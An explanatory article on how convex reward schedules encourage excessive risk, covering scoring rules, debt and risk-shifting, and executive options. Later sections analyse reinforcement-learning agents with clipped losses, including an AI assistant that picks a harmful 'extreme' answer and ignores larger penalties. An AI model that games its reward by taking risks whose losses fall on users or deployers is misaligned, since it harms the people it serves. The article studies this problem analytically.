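# How convex reward schedules push learning agents and forecasters toward excessive risk

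## Reward schedules, risk and scoring rules

A reward schedule is the rule that turns a result into a reward, such as a bonus, a tournament prize, a forecaster's score or the number that a training program feeds back to an AI system. Under a convex schedule, a good result raises the reward more than an equally bad result lowers it. A person or AI system rewarded this way can gain by making results more variable, even if they are no better on average. Economists know the problem from company debt and contests, and statisticians know it from the scoring of forecasts. AI researchers encounter it when they train models by reward and when they rank them on benchmarks. The same basic mathematics of averages explains all these cases.

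### Straight and curved schedules

On a graph of reward against result, a linear schedule is a straight line because each extra point of result adds the same reward. A convex schedule gets steeper as results improve, so the step from 90 to 100 adds more reward than the step from 0 to 10. A concave schedule gets flatter. A convex schedule need not be a smooth curve. If a salesman earns nothing on his first 60 sales and a dollar on each one after that, his schedule is convex because it consists of two straight pieces with an upward bend between them.

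The formal test for convexity is that a straight line joining any two points of the graph never runs below the graph. From this follows Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If X is an uncertain result, f is a convex schedule and E stands for the average over chance, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

Under a convex schedule, the average reward from an uncertain result is at least the reward for the average result. Under a concave schedule it is at most that reward, and under a linear one the two are equal.

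Take an agent who can deliver a certain result of 50 or flip a fair coin between 0 and 100. Both options average 50.

| Schedule | Reward for a certain 50 | Average reward for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (the result itself) | 50 | 50 |
| Convex (the result squared) | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Concave (the square root) | 7.07 | 5 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the comparison within each row matters. Squaring doubles the value of the gamble relative to the sure thing, and taking the square root cuts it by about 30%.

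### Spread, variance and skewness

Moving from the certain 50 to the coin flip is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes results more variable without changing their average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of what makes one uncertain quantity riskier than another with the same average are equivalent. Under the first, the riskier quantity is the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever value the safer one takes. Under the second, it results from shifting probability from the middle of the safer one's distribution to the two ends, perhaps many times, without moving the mean. Under the third, it is the one that no risk-averse person, meaning anyone with a concave utility function, would prefer. Turning a concave function upside down makes it convex, so the third definition implies that a mean-preserving spread never lowers the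 expected reward under any convex schedule.

Variance, the average squared difference from the mean, is the more familiar measure of risk. Every mean-preserving spread that changes the distribution raises its variance, but Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that when two gambles have the same average, the one with the higher variance need not be a spread of the other. Variance also doesn't capture skewness, or lopsidedness. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, and the sign shows which way a lopsided one leans, as Wang (2003) explains in lecture notes that use crop yields as an example. Positive skewness means a long tail of rare, very good results.

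The salesman with the quota of 60 shows why this matters. Each of these gambles averages 50 sales.

| Possible sales | Variance | Skewness | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 70, even odds | 400 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 (80% chance) or 90 (20%) | 400 | +1.5 | 6 |
| 60 (80% chance) or 10 (20%) | 400 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 60 (5 chances in 6) or 0 (1 in 6) | 500 | −1.8 | 0 |

The last gamble has the largest variance but earns him nothing, because all its extra variation lies below the quota. The best gamble for him usually gives a poor result and occasionally a very good one. So "convex schedules reward variance" is a fair summary of only some schedules. It is exactly true when the reward is the square of the outcome, because the expected reward then equals the squared mean plus the variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that only quadratic functions rank gambles of equal mean by variance alone. For other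 convex schedules, it matters where the variation falls.

### When risk is excessive

In economics, the principal is the party whose interests are at stake, and the agent is the party who acts and collects the reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an investor, the principal, who wants to know whether a project will succeed, and an analyst, the agent, who can find out more by doing costly research. The analyst cares about the payment and has no stake in the investor's decision, so the analyst's behavior depends on the payment rule the investor sets.

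Here, a risk is excessive when it raises the agent's expected reward but lowers the expected value to the principal. Some risks are good for the principal. For example, a drug company that can drop its failures and sell its successes may want its researchers to try long shots. If a change makes results more variable but keeps their average the same (a mean-preserving spread), a principal who cares only about the average loses nothing, except perhaps through a larger wage bill. But if large swings in results hurt the principal, the same spread can be excessive.

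Suppose the principal values results linearly but pays the agent the square of the result, and the agent can either deliver a certain 50 or flip a coin between 0 and 90. The flip lowers the average result from 50 to 45 but raises the agent's expected reward from 2,500 to 4,050. The agent gains from any coin flip between 0 and a number above 70.7. At 70.7 it is indifferent, even though the average result is about 35, nearly 30% less than the certain 50. The square-root schedule, by contrast, makes the agent too cautious. Under it, the agent does better to keep the certain 50 than to flip a coin between 0 and 190, which averages 95.

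Few principals would choose to reward an agent in proportion to the square of its performance. Convexity more often arises as a side effect of limiting the agent's losses (limited liability) or rewarding only the winner.

A convex reward schedule can also favour risk-taking in an agent that isn't a person and doesn't want anything. In reinforcement learning, engineers train an AI system by trial and reward. The system follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The training program runs the policy many times, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that actions with better-than-usual rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Over many rounds this moves the policy toward higher expected reward. A certain reward of 50 and a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 100 have the same average effect on the policy,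 so the standard learner is neutral to risk in the reward. But it is not neutral to risk in the underlying result if the reward is a curved function of that result. If the engineers compute the reward by squaring the result, the same procedure favours a coin flip between results of 0 and 100 over a certain 50, because the coin flip gives an average reward of 5,000 and the certain result gives 2,500.

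People are often risk-averse, which can offset a convex reward schedule. If someone's pay is the square of her result, and her satisfaction grows as the square root of her pay, then her satisfaction is proportional to her result and the two effects cancel. A standard reinforcement learner maximizes average reward, so it has no such risk aversion unless its designers give it a different objective.

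### Proper scoring rules

The theory of honest incentives is most exact in forecasting. A forecaster reports a probability r that an event will happen, and a scoring rule later assigns a number based on r and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under some rules, she may score better by reporting something other than what she believes. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if reporting her true belief gives her an expected score at least as high as any other report, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one.

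Proper scoring rules grew out of weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the general condition for such a score.

Brier's rule is the quadratic score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines it as 1 − (r − x)², which runs from 0 for a fully confident forecast that is wrong to 1 for one that is right. The other standard choice, which dates back to Good in 1952, is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

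To see why honesty pays under the quadratic score, let p be the forecaster's true belief and average over the two outcomes. Her expected score comes to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The middle term is her uncertainty about the event, which her report doesn't affect. The last term is a penalty for the distance between her report r and her belief p, and it is zero only when r = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is also zero only at r = p.

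Here are the expected scores for someone who believes an event has a 75% chance of happening. The last column adds a third rule, under which her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

| Report | Quadratic (×100) | Logarithmic | Probability on the outcome (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | −0.69 | 50 |
| 75% | 81.25 | −0.56 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 79 | −0.65 | 70 |
| 100% | 75 | minus infinity | 75 |

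Under both standard scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. Under the third rule, they do best by claiming false certainty, even though forecasts closer to the outcome score higher. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a public forecasting site, illustrates this with a fair die. Forecasting the true 17% chance of a six averages 0.72 under this rule, while forecasting 5% averages 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

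Of the two proper scores, only the quadratic score limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Metaculus notes that under the logarithmic rule, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The site therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

### Convex in the belief, convex in the score

Convexity also appears in the theory of proper scores, where it is harmless. Let G(p) denote the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which rises from 0.75 at a belief of 50% to 1 at a belief of 0% or 100%, so its graph is U-shaped. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild technical condition, a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function of this kind.

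The reason is geometric. Choosing a report r amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the cup at r. The height of that line at probability 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not. The forecaster's expected score is the height of her chosen line above her true belief. Since a convex curve never dips below a line that touches it in this way, she can do no better than the line that touches at her own belief. (Some authors, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, treat scores as penalties, which turns the cup upside down and makes the function concave. Nothing else changes.)

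A convex G rewards the analyst for gathering information. Suppose she puts the project's chances at 50%, and research would move her to 25% or 75% with equal probability. Without the research, she expects a quadratic score of 75 out of 100. With it, she expects 81.25 whichever way the news goes, so the research is worth doing if it costs her less than 6.25 points. The gain follows from Jensen's inequality, because learning spreads her beliefs around their old average and a convex G is higher on average when beliefs are spread out. If she reports 75% while still believing 50%, she doesn't get this gain, and her expected score drops to 68.75. Liu and Saona look for the rule with bounded payments that makes the gain from learning as large as possible.

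A payout that is convex in the score can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose an organiser keeps the quadratic score, on its scale from 0 to 1, and pays each forecaster its square. A forecaster who believes 75% now expects 0.707 from the honest report and 0.75 from claiming certainty. Her best report is 3p − 1 for beliefs between one third and two thirds, so a belief of 60% becomes a report of 80%. Above two thirds she should report 100%, and below one third she should report zero. The quadratic score is still proper, but she is now maximising the average of its square. Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Liu and Saona show that a sufficiently risk-averse analyst who believes 75% will report 50%, because that guarantees a payment of 75, while the honest report could leave her with 43.75.

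The forecasting site Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, a logarithmic measure of how far she beat the other forecasters, and pays nothing for a negative total. It squares the totals to encourage people to forecast every question and start early, and describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That seems right for a forecaster well ahead of the field, because one question changes her total only a little, and the squared curve is almost straight over so short a range. It is less convincing for someone whose total is near zero, because the payout is flat below zero and rises above it, so a failed gamble loses her almost no prize money.

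## How debt leads owners to choose riskier projects

Borrowing gives a company's owners a convex reward schedule. The owners keep whatever the company is worth beyond its debts. Limited liability caps their losses, so if the company is worth less than it owes, they can walk away and the lenders bear the rest of the loss.

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large corporation by putting in a little of her own money and borrowing the rest. Their main answer was that no lender would advance $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000. She would have a strong incentive to try ventures with very high payoffs and little chance of success, because she would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when your own liability is limited to a small stake.

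### Two projects with the same average

In Jensen and Meckling's model, the owner of a firm also manages it and can take one of two projects. The projects cost the same and have the same expected payoff, but one has a higher variance. They also assume that both projects are equally exposed to movements in the overall market, so investors would pay the same price for either. An owner who picks a project before selling shares or bonds therefore has no reason to prefer one over the other. But suppose she borrows first, promising to take the safer project, and only then picks.

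When the debt falls due, the lender receives the full debt or, if the firm is worth less than that, the whole firm. The owner receives what is left, if anything. Her payoff is zero until the firm's value exceeds the debt and then rises one for one with that value, so it is convex, like the pay of the salesman with a quota of 60. The lender's payoff rises one for one up to the amount of the debt and then stays flat, so it is concave. The two payoffs add up to the value of the firm, so a mean-preserving spread doesn't change their expected total, and any expected gain to the owner is an equal expected loss to the lender.

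Black and Scholes, who published a formula for valuing options in 1973, argued that the shareholders of an indebted company hold a call option on it. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price (the strike price) on a set date. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or leave it to them. Robert Merton showed that such an option becomes more valuable as the variance of the underlying asset rises. The riskier project therefore makes the owner's equity worth more and the debt worth less. An owner can gain at the lenders' expense by selling bonds at a price appropriate to the safer project and then switching to the riskier one. Economists call this asset substitution, or risk-shifting.

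Say the firm owes 100. The safe project pays a certain 110, so the lender gets 100 and the owner gets 10. The risky project pays 200 or 20 with equal chance, which also averages 110. The owner then gets 100 or nothing, an average of 50, and the lender gets 100 or 20, an average of 60. Choosing the risky project therefore moves 40, on average, from the lender to the owner.

### A worse project that pays the owner more

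If the riskier project only transferred value from the lender to the owners, the lender would have reason to complain, but the total value would be no smaller. Jensen and Meckling then considered a case in which the riskier project is also worth less in total. Lowering the gamble's good outcome from 200 to 180 gives an example.

| Average payoff | Safe project (110) | Gamble on 200 or 20 | Gamble on 180 or 20 |
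|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Lender | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 110 | 100 |

The owner still gains 30 by switching, even though the firm as a whole loses 10. Write S for the value of the owner's equity, B for the value of the debt and V for their total, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one. Then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owner's gain is the lender's loss minus the fall in total value, here 40 − 10 = 30. She will switch to the riskier project whenever the lender's loss exceeds the fall in total value.

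The waste can be much larger than this. Since the owner gets nothing from any outcome below 100, she doesn't care how far below 100 a bad outcome falls, and she prefers any even gamble whose good outcome is above 120. A coin flip between 125 and zero lowers the firm's expected value by 47.5, to 62.5, but raises her expected payoff from 10 to 12.5.

The owner prefers the gamble only if the debt is large enough. If the firm owed only 40, she would expect 70 from either the safe project or the gamble on 180 or 20. With any smaller debt she would prefer the safe project, because her gain at the lender's expense would be less than the 10 in lost value. So a lender can remove this particular temptation by requiring the owner to put in enough of her own money.

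Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a numerical example of the same conflict in 1972, but judged it probably unimportant in practice. They reasoned that projects that add to a firm's total value generally help both shareholders and lenders. Jensen and Meckling replied that whether the conflict mattered in practice was an empirical question, and that an owner could also gain from projects that reduce the firm's total value.

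### Who bears the loss

Lenders can anticipate this. Suppose they value a claim at its average payoff and charge no interest for time. A lender who trusts the owner to take the safe project pays 100 today for a promise of 100 later. A lender who expects her to switch to the gamble on 180 or 20 pays only 60 for the same promise. The owner then has 60 in cash and a stake worth 40, for a total of 100. With the safe project and a trusting lender, she would have had 110. The lender breaks even, and the owner bears the loss of 10. If she needs the full 100 today, she must promise to repay 180, which leaves her nothing even when the gamble succeeds.

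For this reason Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders with accurate expectations don't lose on average, and that the owner bears the cost of her incentive to take risks through the price of her debt. Later economists disputed this. According to *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt*, Barnea, Haugen and Senbet (1981) held that bondholders bear the cost because it affects the supply of debt, and Roberts and Viscione (1984) concluded that bondholders bear part of it.

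A lender who foresees the switch can price the debt fairly, but the owner will still switch. Once she has the lender's money, the gamble is still worth 40 to her and the safe project 10. Before she borrows, she would therefore pay up to 10 to commit herself to the safe project.

Lenders can limit this risk-taking with covenants, clauses in the loan agreement that restrict what the firm may do. Common covenants restrict dividends and further borrowing, or require the firm to keep a certain amount of working capital. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could fully protect lenders. The contract would have to cover most of the firm's operations, including the riskiness of each project, and since managers make decisions continuously, the lenders would almost have to run the firm themselves. Covenants are also costly to write and enforce, and they sometimes block a project that would have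 benefited everyone.

Lenders can also monitor the firm, and they subtract the expected cost from what they pay for the debt. The owner therefore prefers whichever way of ensuring the safe project costs least. If she can guarantee it herself at a cost of 4, she ends up with 106 instead of 100. If the lender can ensure it by monitoring at a cost of 3, she should grant the lender that right, because she then ends up with 107. Sometimes the owner can supply information more cheaply than the lender can gather it, because she already collects most of the figures for her own use. She may then agree to publish accounts and pay an outside auditor to check them.

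Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders with enough control could force the firm into projects that are too safe, which would protect the debt but lower the value of the firm. Debt can also cause too little investment, as well as too much risk. They cite Stewart Myers, who showed in 1975 that owners of an indebted firm may turn down a profitable project if most of the gains would go to the lenders.

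### What indebted companies do

Oil and gas drilling offers an unusually clear measure of risk because companies separately report their spending on exploratory and development wells. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected these figures for 184 firms. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells. In years when a firm's debt burden was in the top quarter of the sample, exploration's share of its investment was about 22% lower, the opposite of what we would expect if asset substitution were common. Firms also reduced risk in the years before bankruptcy. Because firms choose their own debt, Gilje also examined the commodity shocks of 1998 and 2008, which raised debt burdens for reasons outside the firms' control, and again found that the affected firms took less risk.

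The cuts were largest at firms with bank loans, short-term debt and strict financial covenants. None of the banks had restricted exploration directly, so Gilje suggests that they influenced it indirectly through covenants on the firms' finances. That fits Jensen and Meckling's account of why lenders write covenants, though the firms may also have been protecting their reputations so that they could borrow again.

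Other evidence shows risk-shifting where lenders have less control. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) uses hurricanes as a source of financial trouble that firms had not brought on themselves. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms shifted toward riskier business by closing low-risk lines with good prospects, and an abnormally high number of these firms then failed. Highly distressed firms did not take more risk, and data on covenant violations suggest that their creditors had stepped in to prevent it.

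A firm can also take risk outside its main business. Chen and Duchin (2024), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*, found that after oil prices crashed in 2014, distressed firms with large short-term liabilities bought substantially more risky financial assets, including shares, corporate debt and mortgage-backed securities. In Gilje's data, by contrast, short-term debt was associated with safer drilling. A lender who watches only the drilling program could therefore miss the risk in a firm's financial holdings. Together, these studies suggest that the incentive Jensen and Meckling described is real but that lenders often contain it.

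### Why convex pay does not always raise risk

Many people apply the same logic to the managers of large companies, whose pay often includes stock options. An executive stock option is a call option on the company's shares, usually with a strike price equal to the share price on the grant date. If the price rises, the executive earns the difference, and if it falls, the option pays nothing. *Swinging for the Fences* (Shue and Townsend, 2013) quotes the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's conclusion that under such pay "executives could win more than they could lose", which encouraged both risk and borrowing.

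But Jensen's inequality guarantees only that a spread doesn't lower the manager's average pay. Most managers are risk-averse, so a spread can still leave them less satisfied. Stephen Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, showed that no pay schedule makes everyone more willing to take risks. He divided a schedule's influence into three effects.

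Let U be the manager's utility from wealth, and let A = −U″/U′ measure her aversion to small risks at a given level of wealth. If a schedule f turns the result x into her wealth, her utility from the result is U(f(x)). Differentiating this twice gives her aversion to risk in the result:

A(f(x)) · f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x).

The last term, the convexity effect, makes her more willing to take risks, and it is larger where the schedule curves upward more sharply. The slope f′ in the first term produces the magnification effect. A steeper schedule makes her more cautious because her wealth changes more for a given change in the result. The factor A(f(x)) produces the translation effect, because the schedule also determines how rich she is, and people usually mind a given risk less when they are richer.

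These effects can pull the same manager in different directions. Suppose she has $100,000 in other wealth and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, so she values an even gamble at the square root of the product of its two outcomes. A safe plan will put the share price at $100, and a risky plan will put it at $80 or $125 with equal chance, for an average of $102.50. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

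| What she receives | Wealth, safe plan | Wealth, risky plan | What the risky plan is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 options at a strike of $60 | 140 | 120 or 165 | 140.7 |
| 5,000 options at a strike of $60 | 300 | 200 or 425 | 291.5 |
| The same 5,000 options and $400,000 in salary | 700 | 600 or 825 | 703.6 |
| 5,000 options at a strike of $100 | 100 | 100 or 225 | 150 |

With 1,000 options at a strike of $60, she takes the risky plan. With 5,000, she refuses it because magnification puts too much of her wealth at stake. Adding a large salary makes her willing to take it again, through translation. In all three cases the share price stays above $60, so her pay rises linearly with the price and convexity plays no role. At a strike of $100, she has nothing to lose from the risky plan, and convexity leads her to take it.

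Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on a portfolio and can change its riskiness as he goes along. As the portfolio's value falls toward zero, he raises its volatility without limit. In other circumstances, he may choose less volatility than if he were investing his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce it further. His best strategy leaves the option either far above the strike price or far below it. (A money manager with this kind of contract can also use risk to fake skill, which is a separate problem.)

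Something similar may happen as executives accumulate options over the years. Billings (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risktaking*, predicts that managers with large holdings will become more protective of the wealth they have in one company, so each increase in their incentive to take risks will raise risky investment by less than the one before.

### The evidence from executive stock options

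Theory allows either answer, so economists have tried to measure the effect. They describe a manager's holdings by vega, which is how much the holdings gain in value when the share price becomes more volatile, and delta, which is how much they gain when the share price rises. Vega corresponds to Ross's convexity effect and delta to his magnification effect. A simple comparison of companies can't isolate the effect, because a company with risky opportunities may grant more options to get its managers to pursue them.

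Several studies rely on a change in US accounting rules. Companies could once record an option's cost as the amount by which the share price exceeded the strike price on the grant date, which was usually zero because the two prices were equal. A new standard, FAS 123R, took effect at the end of 2005 and made companies deduct the estimated fair value of options from their earnings. This made options less attractive for a reason unrelated to how much risk a company should take.

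Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that options' share of CEO pay then fell by about 17 percentage points. Vega also fell, but they found little sign that companies invested or borrowed more cautiously or became less risky. They concluded that companies had granted options largely for the accounting benefit. Chava and Purnanandam (2010) studied the same change and found that companies with weaker risk incentives borrowed less and held more cash.

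The accounting change has drawbacks as an experiment. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, point out that companies that cut options tended to grant more stock instead, and stock also affects a risk-averse manager's choices. Some of that stock paid out only above a performance threshold, so its payoff was also convex. The change also took effect for all companies at once, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without it.

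One response is to compare affected companies with ones that the rule left mostly unaffected. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2015) does this for hedging by oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2006. Hedging is the use of contracts that protect a producer against price swings. The mostly unaffected producers had not paid their CEOs in options or had already chosen to record the full cost. The rule led the other producers to hedge about 27 percentage points more of their production, up from an average of about 23%. Their cash flow also became less volatile.

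The direction of this result seems more certain than its size. In an earlier draft that used slightly different years and a simpler comparison, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2013) estimated an increase of 13.6 points. They also suggest that Hayes and colleagues found so little because a firm can change its hedging overnight, while changes in borrowing and investment take much longer.

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, objected to the usual measure of risk, share-price volatility. Volatility depends on the whole market as well as on the manager's decisions, and it is mechanically linked to vega because it is an input to vega's formula. They instead treated each company as a portfolio of business segments and estimated its risk from the share returns of firms that operate in only one industry. After the accounting change, companies that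 had relied heavily on options reduced this risk by about 8% compared with the rest. They did so by opening safer lines of business and closing riskier ones, while total investment stayed about the same.

The earlier risk may not have been excessive. The safer segments had poorer growth opportunities, so Carline and colleagues conclude that the managers had become too cautious, which hurt shareholders. Most of a manager's wealth and career may depend on one company, while its shareholders can spread their money over many. A convex schedule that offsets the manager's caution can therefore benefit shareholders.

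Shue and Townsend avoided the accounting change by using the timing of option grants. Many boards set a CEO's grants for several years at a time, most often two. Under a fixed-value plan, the CEO receives options worth the same amount each year, and the amount tends to jump when a new plan begins. A board might start a new plan early because the company's prospects have changed, so Shue and Townsend predicted each start from the length of the previous plan. If a CEO's plans began in 1990 and 1992, for example, they predicted another in 1994. In the predicted years, the value of new options grew by about 15% more than in other years, and share prices became more volatile.

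They also used a second type of plan, which gives the CEO the same number of options each year. The value of these grants rises with the share price, so when a whole industry does well, CEOs on fixed-number plans get larger grants than those on fixed-value plans. Comparing the two groups required different assumptions from the first method but gave a similar answer. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of a company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.

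Nearly half of that increase came from borrowing. The effects on investment were small and statistically uncertain, so the study is better evidence that options lead to debt than that they lead to riskier projects. Debt and riskier projects are connected, however, because once the company has borrowed, its shares are a call option on the firm, and the CEO's stock option is a call option on those shares.

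In years when option pay was predicted to rise but did not, risk did not rise either. This suggests that higher option pay, rather than something else about the timing, caused risk to rise in the other years. The effect was three to five times as large when the new grant made up a big part of the CEO's total options as when it was a small addition. It also looked about twice as large in finance and technology as elsewhere, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

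A more volatile share price doesn't show that anyone was harmed. There is some weaker evidence that part of the harm from risk-taking falls on people outside the boardroom. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, published by the American Accounting Association, covers 1,916 US firms from 2000 to 2018 and reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in a CEO's vega is associated with 6.7% more labor and safety violations. This is a correlation, and companies that grant many options may differ in other ways.

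Moderate increases in option pay seem to make managers take somewhat more risk. The effect is much smaller than one would calculate from the shape of the payoff alone, and it varies with what the manager already owns.

### A learner without risk aversion

A standard reinforcement learner has no risk aversion, so A is zero in Ross's formula and only the convexity term remains. The magnification and translation effects disappear because multiplying every reward by five, or adding the same amount to each complete run, does not change which policy has the highest expected reward.

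Suppose the owner of the firm with a debt of 100 has only 1 in savings and, like the manager above, has logarithmic utility. The safe project would leave her with 11. The gamble on 180 or 20 would leave her with 81 or 1, which she values the same as a certain 9, so she keeps the safe project even though the gamble's expected payoff to her is four times as high. A learner rewarded with the owner's payoff gets 10 from the safe project and an average of 40 from the gamble, so training favours the gamble if the learner tries it often enough to discover its value. Managers also worry about their reputations and jobs, and lenders watch what they do. An AI agent whose losses are capped faces such restraints only if its designers include them in the reward or impose them from outside.

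## Learning agents that cannot lose more than they have

The law gives a company's owners limited liability, and the rules of a task can give a learning agent the same protection if the task ends when a budget runs out and the agent never bears the rest of the loss. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out how such an agent behaves if it maximises its total reward perfectly. One of their examples is an AI agent that makes financial decisions for a company. Its rewards stop if the company goes bankrupt, but the people who deployed it may still owe the remaining debts.

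### The budget and the clipped reward

In each round of their model, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward R, which can be negative. The reward stands for something real, such as money, and it changes the agent's budget b from one round to the next:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, R).

The second term keeps the budget from falling below zero. If an agent with a budget of 10 incurs a loss of 100, it loses only 10 and the task stops. The agent's effective reward is therefore the clipped reward, max(−b, R), which is convex like the owner's payoff under debt.

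Going broke also costs the agent every later round. From round t onward, the value of a policy to an agent with budget b is

vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) · vₜ₊₁(b′),

where the sum runs over the positive budgets b′ that the agent might have next. The first term favours risk because it ignores losses beyond the budget. The second favours caution because an agent that goes broke earns nothing more. The designers haven't asked for either attitude to risk, only for the largest total reward.

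Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can give a vague answer, a moderate one, or an extreme one that goes into great detail. Suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Clipped average |
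|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90% chance) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With no later rounds to protect, the assistant picks the extreme answer. Clipping reduces the extreme answer's worst loss by 90 and the moderate answer's by only 10. If the principal bears the full loss, this choice lowers the principal's average from 7 to 4.5, so the risk is excessive. The extreme answer has the higher clipped average at any budget below 50.

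### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

With a small budget and few rounds left, the agent is risk-seeking. It chooses the action with the best upside, counting every bad result as zero. In the example, the extreme answer then scores 9.5, the moderate one 9 and the vague one 1.

An agent with a small budget and many rounds left becomes cautious and prefers the option most likely to keep it going, even if the reward is small. The assistant gives vague answers until its budget exceeds 20, the most it can lose on a moderate answer.

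With a large budget, the agent is risk-neutral and picks the action with the highest true average. A budget that could cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always large enough, and this amount shrinks as fewer rounds remain. For the general case, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for each kind of behaviour but do not find the exact boundaries between them.

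A second example uses two coins to show how the number of rounds matters. The safe coin always pays 1. The risky coin wins or loses 10 with equal chance, so it averages zero. An agent starts with a budget of 1 and plays as well as it can after its first choice. The last two columns give the average for a principal who pays losses in full.

| Rounds | Agent's average final budget, safe coin first | Agent's average final budget, risky coin first | Principal's average under the agent's best plan | Principal's average with only safe coins |
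|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

With three rounds, the agent gains a little by gambling first, and the principal loses more than two thirds of what the safe coin would have earned. With ten rounds, the agent would lose too much by going bankrupt early, so the plan that is best for the agent is also best for the principal.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues simulated the assistant problem, the coin problem and a randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20. They computed the best policy for each by working backward from the last round, and compared it with a benchmark agent that always takes the action with the best true average and never goes broke. In the assistant and ten-action problems, agents with small budgets beat the benchmark over very short horizons because they could not lose more than their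 budgets. Over long horizons they fell behind it because they spent many rounds on safe actions with low rewards. The difference shrank toward zero as the budget grew. In the coin problem the agent was never too cautious, since the safe coin also has the better average.

These calculations are for an agent that already knows every probability. They don't show whether a learner that has to discover the probabilities would find the same policy, or how fast.

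### Why larger penalties have no effect

Raising a penalty that already exceeds the assistant's budget doesn't change the assistant's choice. Suppose a principal sees the assistant risking a reward of −100 and raises the penalty to a million. If the budget is 10, both penalties count as −10, so the assistant takes the same risk as before.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewarding an alternative can sometimes steer an agent away from a harmful action. They assume that the principal can adjust rewards according to the result and the current budget but can't see which action the agent took. If another action shares no possible results with the harmful one, the principal can add a bonus to that action's results until the agent prefers it. Only the vague answer leaves the user neutral, so with a budget of 10 and one round left, a bonus of more than 8 when the user is neutral makes the agent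 prefer that answer.

This doesn't get the principal the moderate answer it wants. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user, and a bonus for satisfaction helps the extreme answer slightly more. With the other rewards unchanged, the assistant would choose the moderate answer only if the principal attached a positive reward to a dissatisfied user. The vague answer is worth just 1 to the principal, compared with an average of 4.5 for the extreme one. Steering the assistant toward the vague answer makes sense only if the principal actually loses more than 170 when the user is very dissatisfied, or is especially averse to that result.

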